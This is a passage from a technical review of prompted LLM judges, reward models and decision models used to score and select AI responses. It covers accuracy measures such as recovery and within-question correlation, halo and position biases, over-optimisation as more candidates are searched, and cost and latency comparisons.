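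Newer models that reason before answering follow such rules much better. GPT-6.1-sol read the responses themselves. With the rule in its prompt, it never picked a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt didn't say how to handle conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the priority behind its choice. A developer who wants particular weights should therefore state them in the prompt, or have the judge score each attribute and compute the weighted sum outside the model.

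### When shared ratings fit one person badly

Correct weights help little if the attribute scores don't reflect how the user sees the answers. Pan, Xia and colleagues tested this without a language model, using MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then choose an overall winner. They used a rule that picked the response that was better on at least one attribute and worse on none.

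The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own attribute ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three people's ratings. The increase was similar with just one other person's ratings, so averaging didn't cause it.

Part of the gap may come from the halo effect, which would make people's own ratings predict their choices unusually well. Even so, Ruth may disagree with a judge about which answer is more honest, and changing the weights would not resolve that disagreement.

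A few choices from each person also do little to narrow down their weights. For each of 80 raters, the researchers took up to four comparisons in which the attributes conflicted, and kept every set of weights that fitted the rater's choices. This settled only 110 more of 4,847 later comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of those 110, and 16 of the 106 were settled incorrectly.

### Prompted judges and reward models by task

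Cao and colleagues tested fine-tuned generative judges, which write a verdict, rather than reward models, which output a number. The crossover between 256 and about 2,000 labels may therefore not apply to reward models.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) tested ways of producing numerical scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs nearly matched the best prompted judge, a 72-billion-parameter model with five examples, at rating texts for fear of immigration. For grandstanding, a much smaller model trained on 500 pairs beat the best prompt, although it needed more data to match the prompt's accuracy on the absolute level of the scores. Training directly on numerical scores was less efficient than training on pairs, and the error didn't fall steadily as labels increased. A builder who wants to score an attribute such as care for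 a target profile will probably need well over 500 ratings.

For selecting among many answers, the most detailed comparison is JETTS, a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Language models wrote ten answers to each question, and a judge or reward model picked one. The score compares these picks with the model's answer under greedy decoding (its greedy answer):

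h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Each p is average performance, and the oracle always picks the best of the ten. If the greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the judge's picks 65% and the oracle's picks 80%, then h is 0.25. A negative h means the greedy answer would have been the better choice.

The best judge had 70 billion parameters and the largest reward model had 27 billion. That judge scored 0.177, compared with 0.113 for the best reward model and −0.193 for random choice. Both kinds of scorer usually helped most with following instructions and less with maths, and they mostly made results on code worse. Reward models did better than judges when the scorer had to guide an answer step by step. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to rate partial solutions, scored 0.195, compared with 0.138 for the best judge.

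All ten judges on the leaderboard were fine-tuned for judging. The only prompted general model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, did about as well as taking the greedy answer. Fine-tuned judges of similar size were much better on instructions and somewhat better on maths, but worse on code.

The judges also usually did better when they compared answers in pairs than when they rated each answer alone from 1 to 5, where they often gave several the top score. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons.

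*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison. Its reward model, trained from Qwen3-8B on about 55,000 labelled pairs, lists the differences between two answers, marks which ones matter, turns those into a rubric and picks the better answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each scorer got right.

| Task | GPT-4o, prompted | ArmoRM, numerical scores | RIGHTDIFF, written reasons |
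|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, hard chat | 76.1 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 88.1 | 97.3 | 86.2 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.2 | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 67.5 | 57.5 | 75.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 63.6 | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.7 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

ArmoRM's large lead on reasoning disappears on RM-Bench, where its scores for maths and code are only slightly above chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so prompted judges can now do better than the table shows.

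Labels from the task itself matter most for questions of taste. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of short stories from Reddit, using votes to measure preference. The best model agreed with readers 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Label quality mattered more than quantity. The accuracy of a small model trained on up to a million less filtered pairs levelled off at 65% to 70%, partly because the model had learned to prefer longer stories.

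Reward models with no training on the task have no such lead. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts without factual or grammatical errors. Reward models that output a number averaged 52.7% accuracy and prompted judges 53.9%, both close to chance. One reward model that writes out its reasoning reached 81.8% in English, but two similar models scored between 50% and 63%. Written reasoning doesn't reliably raise accuracy. When Fein and colleagues added it to their generative reward models, accuracy fell from about 78% to 72%.

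*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tests the task closest to steering by moral values. Given a situation, such as stealing food for orphans, and a value, such as the right to life, a model decides whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. GPT-4.1 with a prompt was right 76.5% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62.4% with a prompt, 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.1% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. But when all three verdicts counted equally, GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead of Llama, at 72.3% to 71.6%.

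Reinforcement learning needed only 10% to 20% of the training examples to match the other fine-tuning methods. But the dataset contains 218,000 labelled cases, so 10% would still be more than 20,000. The researchers add that their approach does not improve results on a new kind of question without labels for it.

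## Detecting errors in the scores

Knowing that a scorer is right 75% of the time on a benchmark may not be enough to tell whether its mistakes would give a user the wrong answer. To find out, a developer needs a few hundred typical questions, the candidate answers the system would choose among, and human ratings of those candidates on each attribute. The audit should start with the answers chosen using the scores. If those are poor, the developer can look for causes, such as a scorer that doesn't distinguish well between attributes or that prefers long answers.

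### Measure the choices within each question

Selecting among answers to a question requires a judge that can tell those answers apart. Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings across all questions, but some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge whose scores reflect only this difference between questions can still correlate highly with human ratings.

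In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The correlation between its ratings and the quality scores supplied with the data was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each question's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same question.

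A more direct measure is recovery, which works like the JETTS score but measures improvement over random choice instead of over the greedy answer:

recovery = (q_judge − q_random) / (q_best − q_random)

Each q is the average quality of the selected answers. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Ties were a major cause. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. In Landesberg's example, four answers deserve 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random, so the average quality is 0.74 and recovery is zero. If the judge could narrow the set to the best two, the average quality would be 0.80 and recovery would be 37%.

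The overall correlation can be high despite this failure. Suppose a second question has four answers that all deserve 0.20, and the judge gives each of these 0.20 and each of the first four 0.75. Across the eight answers, its scores have a 0.97 correlation with true quality, but they don't help choose among the answers to either question.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the questions.

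| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within questions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The gap appears in all five judges, but the best one recovered more than three times as much as the worst. They are all at least a generation old, so current judges may do better. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-question correlation of about 0.4.

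The audit should use candidates like those the live system produces. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the GPT-5 test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers.

When the goal is a target profile, the recovery formula measures quality by how close a response's human ratings are to that profile. Developers should also compute the within-question correlation for each attribute. This is most important for complexity, because its ratings in HelpSteer2 vary mainly between questions.

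### Find out what breaks the ties

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can reveal preferences that don't show up in its separate ratings. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate ratings to 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the recovery figures. But where the ratings had tied and the reference scores differed, direct comparison gave a verdict on 97.9% of pairs, and 78.5% of those verdicts were correct.

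The advantage of comparisons disappeared when the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing all six pairs. On 100 questions, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with ratings and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 questions, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with ratings and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the ratings. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main test, so the exact figures may not hold in other tests. A developer should test both formats with the number of candidates the system will use.

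A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra levels. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10, and ties between responses fell in all eight settings. But GPT-5 already had 101 levels to choose from and didn't use most of them. Averaging several samples, as Adams and colleagues do, also breaks many ties.

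Landesberg tested whether a narrow margin between the top two candidates' scores helps locate errors, by simulating a system that could replace the judge's choice with the best answer on a quarter of the questions. Picking the questions with the narrowest margins captured only 5% of the possible benefit, mainly because the top scores were nearly always tied. When the judge also gave a 95% confidence interval for each score, picking the questions with the widest intervals captured 26%. The intervals were too narrow, since they contained the correct value only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative. Scores on several attributes should produce fewer exact ties, so margins may be more useful for a target profile. The audit can check this by comparing error rates for narrow and wide margins.

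### Separate the gain from the share recovered

Zhang, Li and colleagues report much more encouraging results for selection. Two small language models answered 400 questions about science and medicine, and a judge picked one answer from each set of candidates. With four candidates, the picks scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and with 40 they scored 17.2 points higher. They beat a single answer in all 32 settings.

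These gains are compatible with Landesberg's low recovery, which is the share of the possible improvement that a judge achieves. Suppose single answers average 40 points and the best of four averages 70. A judge whose picks average 47.8 gains 7.8 points but recovers only 26% of the possible 30-point improvement. A mediocre judge can still produce a large gain if the candidates vary widely, as answers from small models often do.

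The judges also had a rubric for each question, and the model that graded the selected answers used the same one. Landesberg's judge had only a general instruction to rate quality. Prompted scoring for a target profile falls between the two, because the prompt defines care but doesn't list what a caring answer to Nadia's question should contain. The result with 40 candidates shows what selection can achieve when the judge has the grading criteria. Selection may achieve less when the judge scores care or honesty.

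Judges also have difficulty with long answers. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted single flaws in the reports and working steps of AI research agents, then checked whether judges scored the original higher. The best judges did so for 47.5% of the reports, 45.7% of the reasoning steps and 54.5% of the steps that used tools. A tie counted as a failure, so a figure below 50% does not necessarily mean that the judge preferred the flawed version. Accuracy was lower when the judge had to pick the original from among four to seven flawed versions.

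GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it scored parts of a report instead of the whole. A judge may similarly overlook one dishonest sentence in a long, otherwise candid answer, so a developer could have the judge score the honesty of each paragraph separately.

Developers can also test an attribute score without collecting new ratings by planting flaws in responses. For example, a developer can add a white lie to an honest answer. The honesty score should fall, and the scores for unrelated qualities such as complexity should stay almost the same.

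### Test whether the attributes have separate scores

The audit should next check for the halo effect by subtracting the human rating from the judge's score for each attribute, then correlating these errors across attributes. If the judge overrates care in the same answers whose honesty it overrates, its scores for the two aren't separate. A high correlation between the scores themselves doesn't prove a halo effect, since helpfulness and correctness are also closely related in human ratings.

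Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a more formal version of this test. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five writing skills. A Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, predicted each score:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − α − δ − τₖ

P(k) is the probability of score level k, θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the skill, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below. The full model also has a term for repeated runs. If a judge likes an essay more than the other raters do and marks it up on every skill, all five scores exceed the model's predictions. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the average correlation between skills in the gap between actual and predicted scores.

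The average halo was 0.26, but judges ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The result of the comparison with people depended on how Sunkavalli made it.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on two sets of English essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Both on the first English set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
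| Both on the second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The first comparison suggests that judges have at least as much halo as people, but when both scored the same essays on the same traits, the judges usually had less. The human figures also rose sharply in the second analysis, although the raters and their scores were the same, because Sunkavalli fitted the Rasch model to people and judges together. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. A developer who wants a human baseline should therefore have people rate the system's own candidates and analyse both sets of ratings together.

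Scoring each skill in a separate call reduced halo in five of six inexpensive judges, and their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports using one call per attribute for steering, though separate calls don't remove halo completely.

The judges also differed in how leniently they scored the essays, an error that matters for target profiles. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores on a scale of 1,000, and the harshest averaged 189 below. All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so comparing correlations would not have detected this difference.

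A constant error in the scores can change which answer the distance rule picks, but not which answer a weighted sum picks. Suppose Nadia's care target is 0.6, two answers deserve 0.6 and 0.75, and the judge scores care 0.15 too low. The answers receive 0.45 and 0.6, so the distance rule picks the second, which is too warm.

Subtracting the judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because it differed from essay to essay. The correction can also become outdated when the model changes, as when scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Sunkavalli estimates that having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect a change of that size at least 86% of the time.

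### Swap the order and vary the length

An evaluator can test for order effects by having the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, did this with 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Preferred the same answer twice | Preferred the same position twice | Tied in one order only | Tied in both orders |
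|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The two smaller judges almost always picked a winner. Llama nearly always chose by position, while the smaller Qwen model often had a stable preference for one wording. A single error rate would hide this difference. The equivalent test for comparative scoring is to score each set of candidates in several orders and count how many selections change.

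Showing the judge two identical answers is an even simpler test, but a judge that always declares a tie would pass it. In another experiment by Usami and colleagues, the larger Qwen model never preferred one of two identical answers on 102 questions. When the answers differed in quality, it picked the correct one 82.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and only 58.8% with a stricter one. The audit therefore also needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

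A bias towards length is harder to test for because a longer answer may actually be better. In Cao and colleagues' data, always choosing the more verbose response would match the reference label 79% of the time on the Nectar dataset and 27% on PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favours long answers could therefore look accurate on Nectar and biased on PPE Best-of-K.

One solution is to compare answers of similar length, as Usami and colleagues did in the 102-question test, where the two answers differed by no more than 20 words. Another is to pad an answer with repetition and check the scores, since its verbosity score should rise but its care and correctness scores should not. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) summarises such tests with a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. In one of its tests, the judge is told that an answer is a refined version of an earlier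 one. A developer could use a similar test to see whether labelling an answer as candid raises its honesty score.

### Compare the scorer with a rule that ignores the response

Comparison with always choosing the most common label is useful for prompted judges as well as reward models. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often judges gave the same rating as people. On HelpSteer2, always predicting the most common rating was right 60.0% of the time, and only one of the seven scoring setups in their main comparison did better, at 63.1%. On a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scored 68.1%. The best judge scored 71.7%, and no judge's lead over the rule was statistically significant.

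A constant gives every candidate the same score, so it recovers none of the possible gain from choosing among them. In Landesberg's test on 300 HelpSteer2 questions, a judge's ratings had a within-question correlation of 0.62 and recovered 49.5% of that gain.

Useful baselines for selection are rules that can pick an answer, such as always choosing the longest one. Another such rule is to choose the answer with the best overall rating, whatever the user's profile. Comparing prompted scoring with this rule would reveal a bias towards high profiles. If prompted scoring picks answers for Ruth no better than the rule does, it isn't steering towards her profile.

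### Check whether more candidates still help

Searching more candidates also turns up larger scoring errors. Over-optimisation occurs when selecting too strongly for those errors makes the chosen answers worse.

Random errors alone make the winning score too high, but they don't necessarily make the choice worse. Suppose the candidates' true care levels and the judge's errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. With four candidates, the winner scores about 0.15 above average, and half of that lead is error. With 40, the lead is about 0.31, and half is still error. The winner's true care is higher with 40 candidates, but its score rises by twice as much as its true care does.

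Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the judge scores ordinary answers correctly, and their care levels average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. One answer in 20 only talks about kindness, and the judge gives it 0.95 although its true care level is 0.3. The system always picks the answer with the highest score.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one misleading answer | Average score of the winner | Average true care of the winner |
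|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.92 | 0.35 |

As the number of candidates grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but its true care falls after four candidates. With 40, the chosen answer is worse than a single random answer. In practice, Jiang and colleagues had to lower the ratings of answers that scored well just by naming the requested values.

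*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) describes two patterns in a mathematical model of selection. When the scorer's standard is close to the correct one, adding candidates steadily reduces the error. If the two standards match exactly and the system always takes the top score, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates cuts the error to a quarter. When the scorer's standard is far from the correct one, the error first falls and then rises as candidates are added.

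Similar patterns appeared in school maths problems. When Mistral-7B judged Llama 3's answers using a simple prompt, errors in the selected answers fell and then rose as candidates were added. With a reward model trained to check each step of a solution, errors fell almost continuously. That reward model was made for maths and was close to an ideal scorer, so the result doesn't show that reward models in general are safe from over-optimisation. A reward model that systematically favours long or flattering answers would have the same problem as the judge in the table. Its finely graded scores rarely tie, so it would also pick a winner when the differences are mostly noise.

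One way to limit the damage is to stop always taking the top score. Halder and Pehlevan select answer i with probability:

P(i) = exp(rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / T)

Here r is an answer's score and T is a temperature. A very low T almost always selects the highest-scoring answer, and a very high T makes the choice nearly random. The weaker judge tested worked best at an intermediate temperature, and a more detailed judging prompt lowered the best temperature. The drawback is that users sometimes get a lower-scoring answer for their profile, even when the scores are right.

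Zhang, Li and colleagues' results were still improving at 40 candidates, so no single limit on the number of candidates applies to every system. A developer can find the limit for a particular system by having people rate the winners from sets of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 40 candidates. If the winners' scores keep rising while the human ratings fall, the system should go back to the number of candidates that had the highest human ratings. Using a second model instead of people is a weaker check, because model judges and lightweight classifiers often make the same mistakes.

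## What each approach costs

A prompted judge costs money every time it scores an answer. With a reward model, the developer pays mostly up front, for labels and training, and very little afterwards. Which is cheaper therefore depends mainly on how many questions the system will handle.

### A formula for the cost

Hosted language models charge by the token, so the cost of judging one question is:

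cost = calls × retries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts are averages per call. The retry multiplier, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) includes in its account of judging costs, is 1 if every call succeeds and higher if the system must repeat any.

The number of calls depends on the number of attributes K, samples S and candidates N. The last column assumes K = 3, S = 5 and N = 8.

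| Method | Calls or passes per question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | S, for each profile | 5 |
| Comparative scoring | K × S | 15 |
| Separate scoring | K × S × N | 120 |
| Reward model with one output per attribute | N | 8 |

A reward model reads each candidate once, and its total cost over Q questions is:

total = labels + training + Q × N × cost per pass

Counting calls exaggerates the differences between prompting methods, because the calls differ in length. Suppose the instructions and question take 300 tokens, five rated examples take 3,000, each candidate takes 250, and the judge writes 40 tokens per candidate to give its reasoning and score. Input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5, the prices that Lail and Markham (2026) list for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*.

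A comparative call then has 5,300 input tokens and 320 output tokens and costs 0.69 cents, so fifteen calls cost 10.4 cents. A separate call costs 0.375 cents, so 120 calls cost 45 cents. Separate scoring needs eight times as many calls but costs only 4.3 times as much, because the total output is the same and each prompt contains one candidate instead of eight.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured a similar effect when they split rubrics into single criteria. The judges received 4.9 times as many requests, but the cost was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high. Output made up most of the bill, and a judge has to reason about each criterion whether it receives them together or separately.

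Prompt caching also lowered costs, because a provider can store the opening of a prompt and charge less when later prompts begin with the same text. For GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges in the study, cached text cost a tenth of the normal input price. Splitting the rubrics multiplied Luna's cost by 1.8, and would have multiplied it by 2.4 without caching. The prompts put the criterion before the answer, so the cache could rarely reuse the answer's text. A developer who scores several attributes could put the question and candidates first and the attribute's definition last, then check that the new order doesn't change the scores.

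### When a reward model pays for itself

The break-even point is the number of questions at which the two approaches have cost the same:

break-even = (labels + training) / (judge's cost per question − reward model's cost per question)

If three people each rate 2,000 responses on all three attributes, at $1 per person per response, the labels cost $6,000. An hour of training on a rented graphics card adds $1.25, and scoring eight candidates for each question costs about 0.05 cents. The rental price and scoring cost come from a system at PayPal, described below. At 10.4 cents per question, comparative scoring costs the same in total after about 58,000 questions.

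The break-even point is sensitive to the judge's price. Some interfaces return several samples for one request and charge for the input only once, which would cut the cost of comparative scoring to 4.0 cents per question and raise the break-even point to about 152,000 questions. Staff time would raise it further, as would a change of attributes, because the developer would have to pay for new ratings.

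The calculation also includes only the cost of the time when the graphics card is busy. A card rented around the clock at $1.25 an hour costs $30 a day, as much as comparative scoring of 290 questions. A system that handles fewer than 290 questions a day would save nothing by running its own reward model on such a card, even if the labels were free.

Labels from a language model make the fixed cost much smaller. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal sorts records of programmers' sessions with AI assistants. A leading language model answered three questions about each session, such as whether it involved coding, for about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions. The researchers used its answers to train a 4-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and costs about $0.06 per 1,000 sessions.

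Training took 41.6 minutes on one graphics card, or $0.87 at the assumed rental price. Labels for the 1,818 training records would cost about $11.50 at the large model's usual rate. The small model would therefore pay for itself after about 2,000 sessions. PayPal has 148,000 records to sort. The estimate excludes earlier rounds of training, test data and staff time.

A model trained on cheap labels learns to imitate the judge that produced them, including its mistakes. The small model agreed with the large one about whether a session involved coding in 85% of test sessions, and about which of eight kinds of work it contained in 68%.

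Labels can also go out of date. When Weng and colleagues had two leading models relabel 500 sessions, the models agreed on 376, but their label matched PayPal's stored one in only 101 of those. A developer may therefore have to pay the "fixed" cost again when the categories or the labelling model change.

### Running times on one graphics card

Adams and colleagues timed each method on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, using profiles that set every attribute. The table gives average seconds per question.

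| Method | Llama, moral questions | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Mistral, moral questions | Mistral, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, one overall score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Direct choice, greedy decoding | 8.2 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Direct choice, five samples | 10.9 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Comparative scoring, greedy decoding | 131.0 | 137.9 | 64.0 | 138.2 |
| Comparative scoring, five samples | 221.4 | 379.8 | 142.1 | 330.8 |

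Comparative scoring took between one and six minutes, far too long for a live conversation. The reward models took less than a third of a second. A single reward model with an output for each attribute should be nearly as fast, because all its outputs are computed from the same hidden state.

With greedy decoding on the moral questions, comparative scoring took the Llama model 16 times as long as direct choice. Scoring required a separate call for each of the six attributes, and each call took about 2.7 times as long, partly because the prompt included five rated examples and the model had to write a reason and a score for every candidate.

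Enforcing the output format added to the delay, because the Outlines library has to check each token against it. Adams and colleagues say that this significantly increases the running time, but they don't report times without it. A faster option is to let the judge write freely and retry when a program can't find the score, as Lail and Markham do. If 2% of replies were unreadable, retries would add about 2% more calls to the judge.

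Five samples took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as one, probably because a graphics card can generate several samples together. A hosted service can also run the calls for all the attributes at once, so the user waits only for the slowest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 1.89 seconds for a judgment by GPT-6 Astra without a written explanation, with one judgment in 20 taking longer than 3.86 seconds. If delays are independent, a system that waits for 15 such calls will exceed 3.86 seconds on about half its questions.

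### Reusing scores for a new mix

Once scores are stored, applying a second profile takes almost no extra computation, while direct choice needs new calls for each profile. Based on the times in the table, comparative scoring with five samples becomes faster overall than direct choice between the 21st and 38th profile for the same question, depending on the model and benchmark.

This saving requires the same question and candidates to come up repeatedly, as they do in a benchmark, in a library of prepared answers, or when one user moves a slider several times to see how the choice changes. A chatbot that writes new candidates for each user has to score each new set. The same holds for a reward model's scores.

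### Averaging scores from a small model

A developer can also save money by using a smaller judge and averaging more of its scores. Lail and Markham, of the evaluation company Composo AI, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, the judge rated four responses separately from 1 to 10, and it succeeded if the correct response had the highest average. They also tried telling the judge in one sentence what mattered for that type of question, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer for maths. The table gives costs relative to one score per response from GPT-5.4.

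| Judge | Scores per response | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | No | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

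The best result, 85.8%, came from a small model at 1.3 times the baseline cost. The criterion contributed only one point of that result. Averaging helped weaker models most. Averaging eight scores instead of using one added 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for the mini version and 19.1 for nano. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain.

Averaging worked largely by breaking ties. GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of questions with one score per response and on 4.5% with an average of eight. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. A system that picked at random between tied answers would get some of those questions right, so it would gain less from averaging.

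Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, even at a temperature of 0, which should remove randomness. The researchers suspect the scores still varied because of small differences in how graphics cards carry out the arithmetic.

Neither of the two more elaborate methods was worth its cost. Sending the mini model's uncertain responses to the full model gave less accuracy for the money than averaging with a criterion. Showing the judge a scored example raised accuracy by one or two points for a single rating and by almost nothing for an average of eight. Scored examples make up more than half the input in the comparative scoring prompt above, so a developer who already averages ratings should test whether the examples are still needed. The examples may matter more for a target profile than for RewardBench 2, which tests only the order of the scores.

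The judges in these tests had reasoning turned off. Reasoning also reduces random variation, so averaging may help less when it is on.

### Decision models

Decision models, which work like PayPal's small model, save money by writing no text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two commercial ones, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three language models from their vendors' cheaper ranges. The judges gave 5,003 verdicts on answers from seven benchmarks, split into nine test sets. In the table, the language models judge one criterion at a time, and the last column shows how often each judge's ratings matched human ratings on HelpSteer2.

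| Judge | Cost of all verdicts | Total time | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | $0.06 | about 150 seconds | 63.1% |
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | 859 seconds | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | 6,298 seconds | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | 950 seconds | 54.6% |
| Most common rating every time | none | none | 60.0% |

The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, including runs in which the language models read whole rubrics, but they rarely had a clear advantage. Each decision model was compared with three language models on nine test sets, and it did significantly worse in at most six of the 27 comparisons. Jev did significantly better in four and the Decider in eight. Many of the other comparisons had too little data to show whether the two models were equally accurate.

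On HelpSteer2, it isn't enough to compare the judges with each other. Gemini was significantly more accurate than Jev and cost 290 times as much, but both were less accurate than the constant answer in the last row. The Decider was more accurate than the constant answer, but not significantly so, and it was trained on data that included HelpSteer2's labels, an advantage the other judges may not have had.

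Using a language model as a second judge helps less than you might expect, because the two kinds of judge make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked three language models' verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors. Some of these cases may be disputed rather than wrong, since the human raters had often disagreed about them.

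Some shared errors are easy to correct. On essays by English learners, Jev and the three language models scored 0.8 to 1.3 levels too low on a five-level scale. Adding one level to every score raised their exact agreement with people from 13–30% to 47–60%. The researchers chose this correction using the same essays, and it made the scores worse on one set of dialogues, so a developer would have to fit it separately for each attribute.

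### Paying for a stronger judge only when needed

A cascade runs a cheap judge on every case and passes the low-confidence ones to a more expensive judge. Shared errors limit its accuracy, because the cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts stand even when they are wrong. With the three cheaper language models as the second judge, no cascade that Rao and Callison-Burch tried beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. But on most test sets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

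Li and colleagues found larger benefits with GPT-6 Astra as the second judge. GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $0.044 for Jev. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

The saving depends on the task. Jev matched GPT-6 at 92.5% on RewardBench, where a judge can usually tell which answer is better by reading them. On JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out the correct answer, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. Skywork V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, also scored lower on JudgeBench (71.1%) than on RewardBench (94.0%). Neither study tested care or deference, which may be easy to judge from the text.

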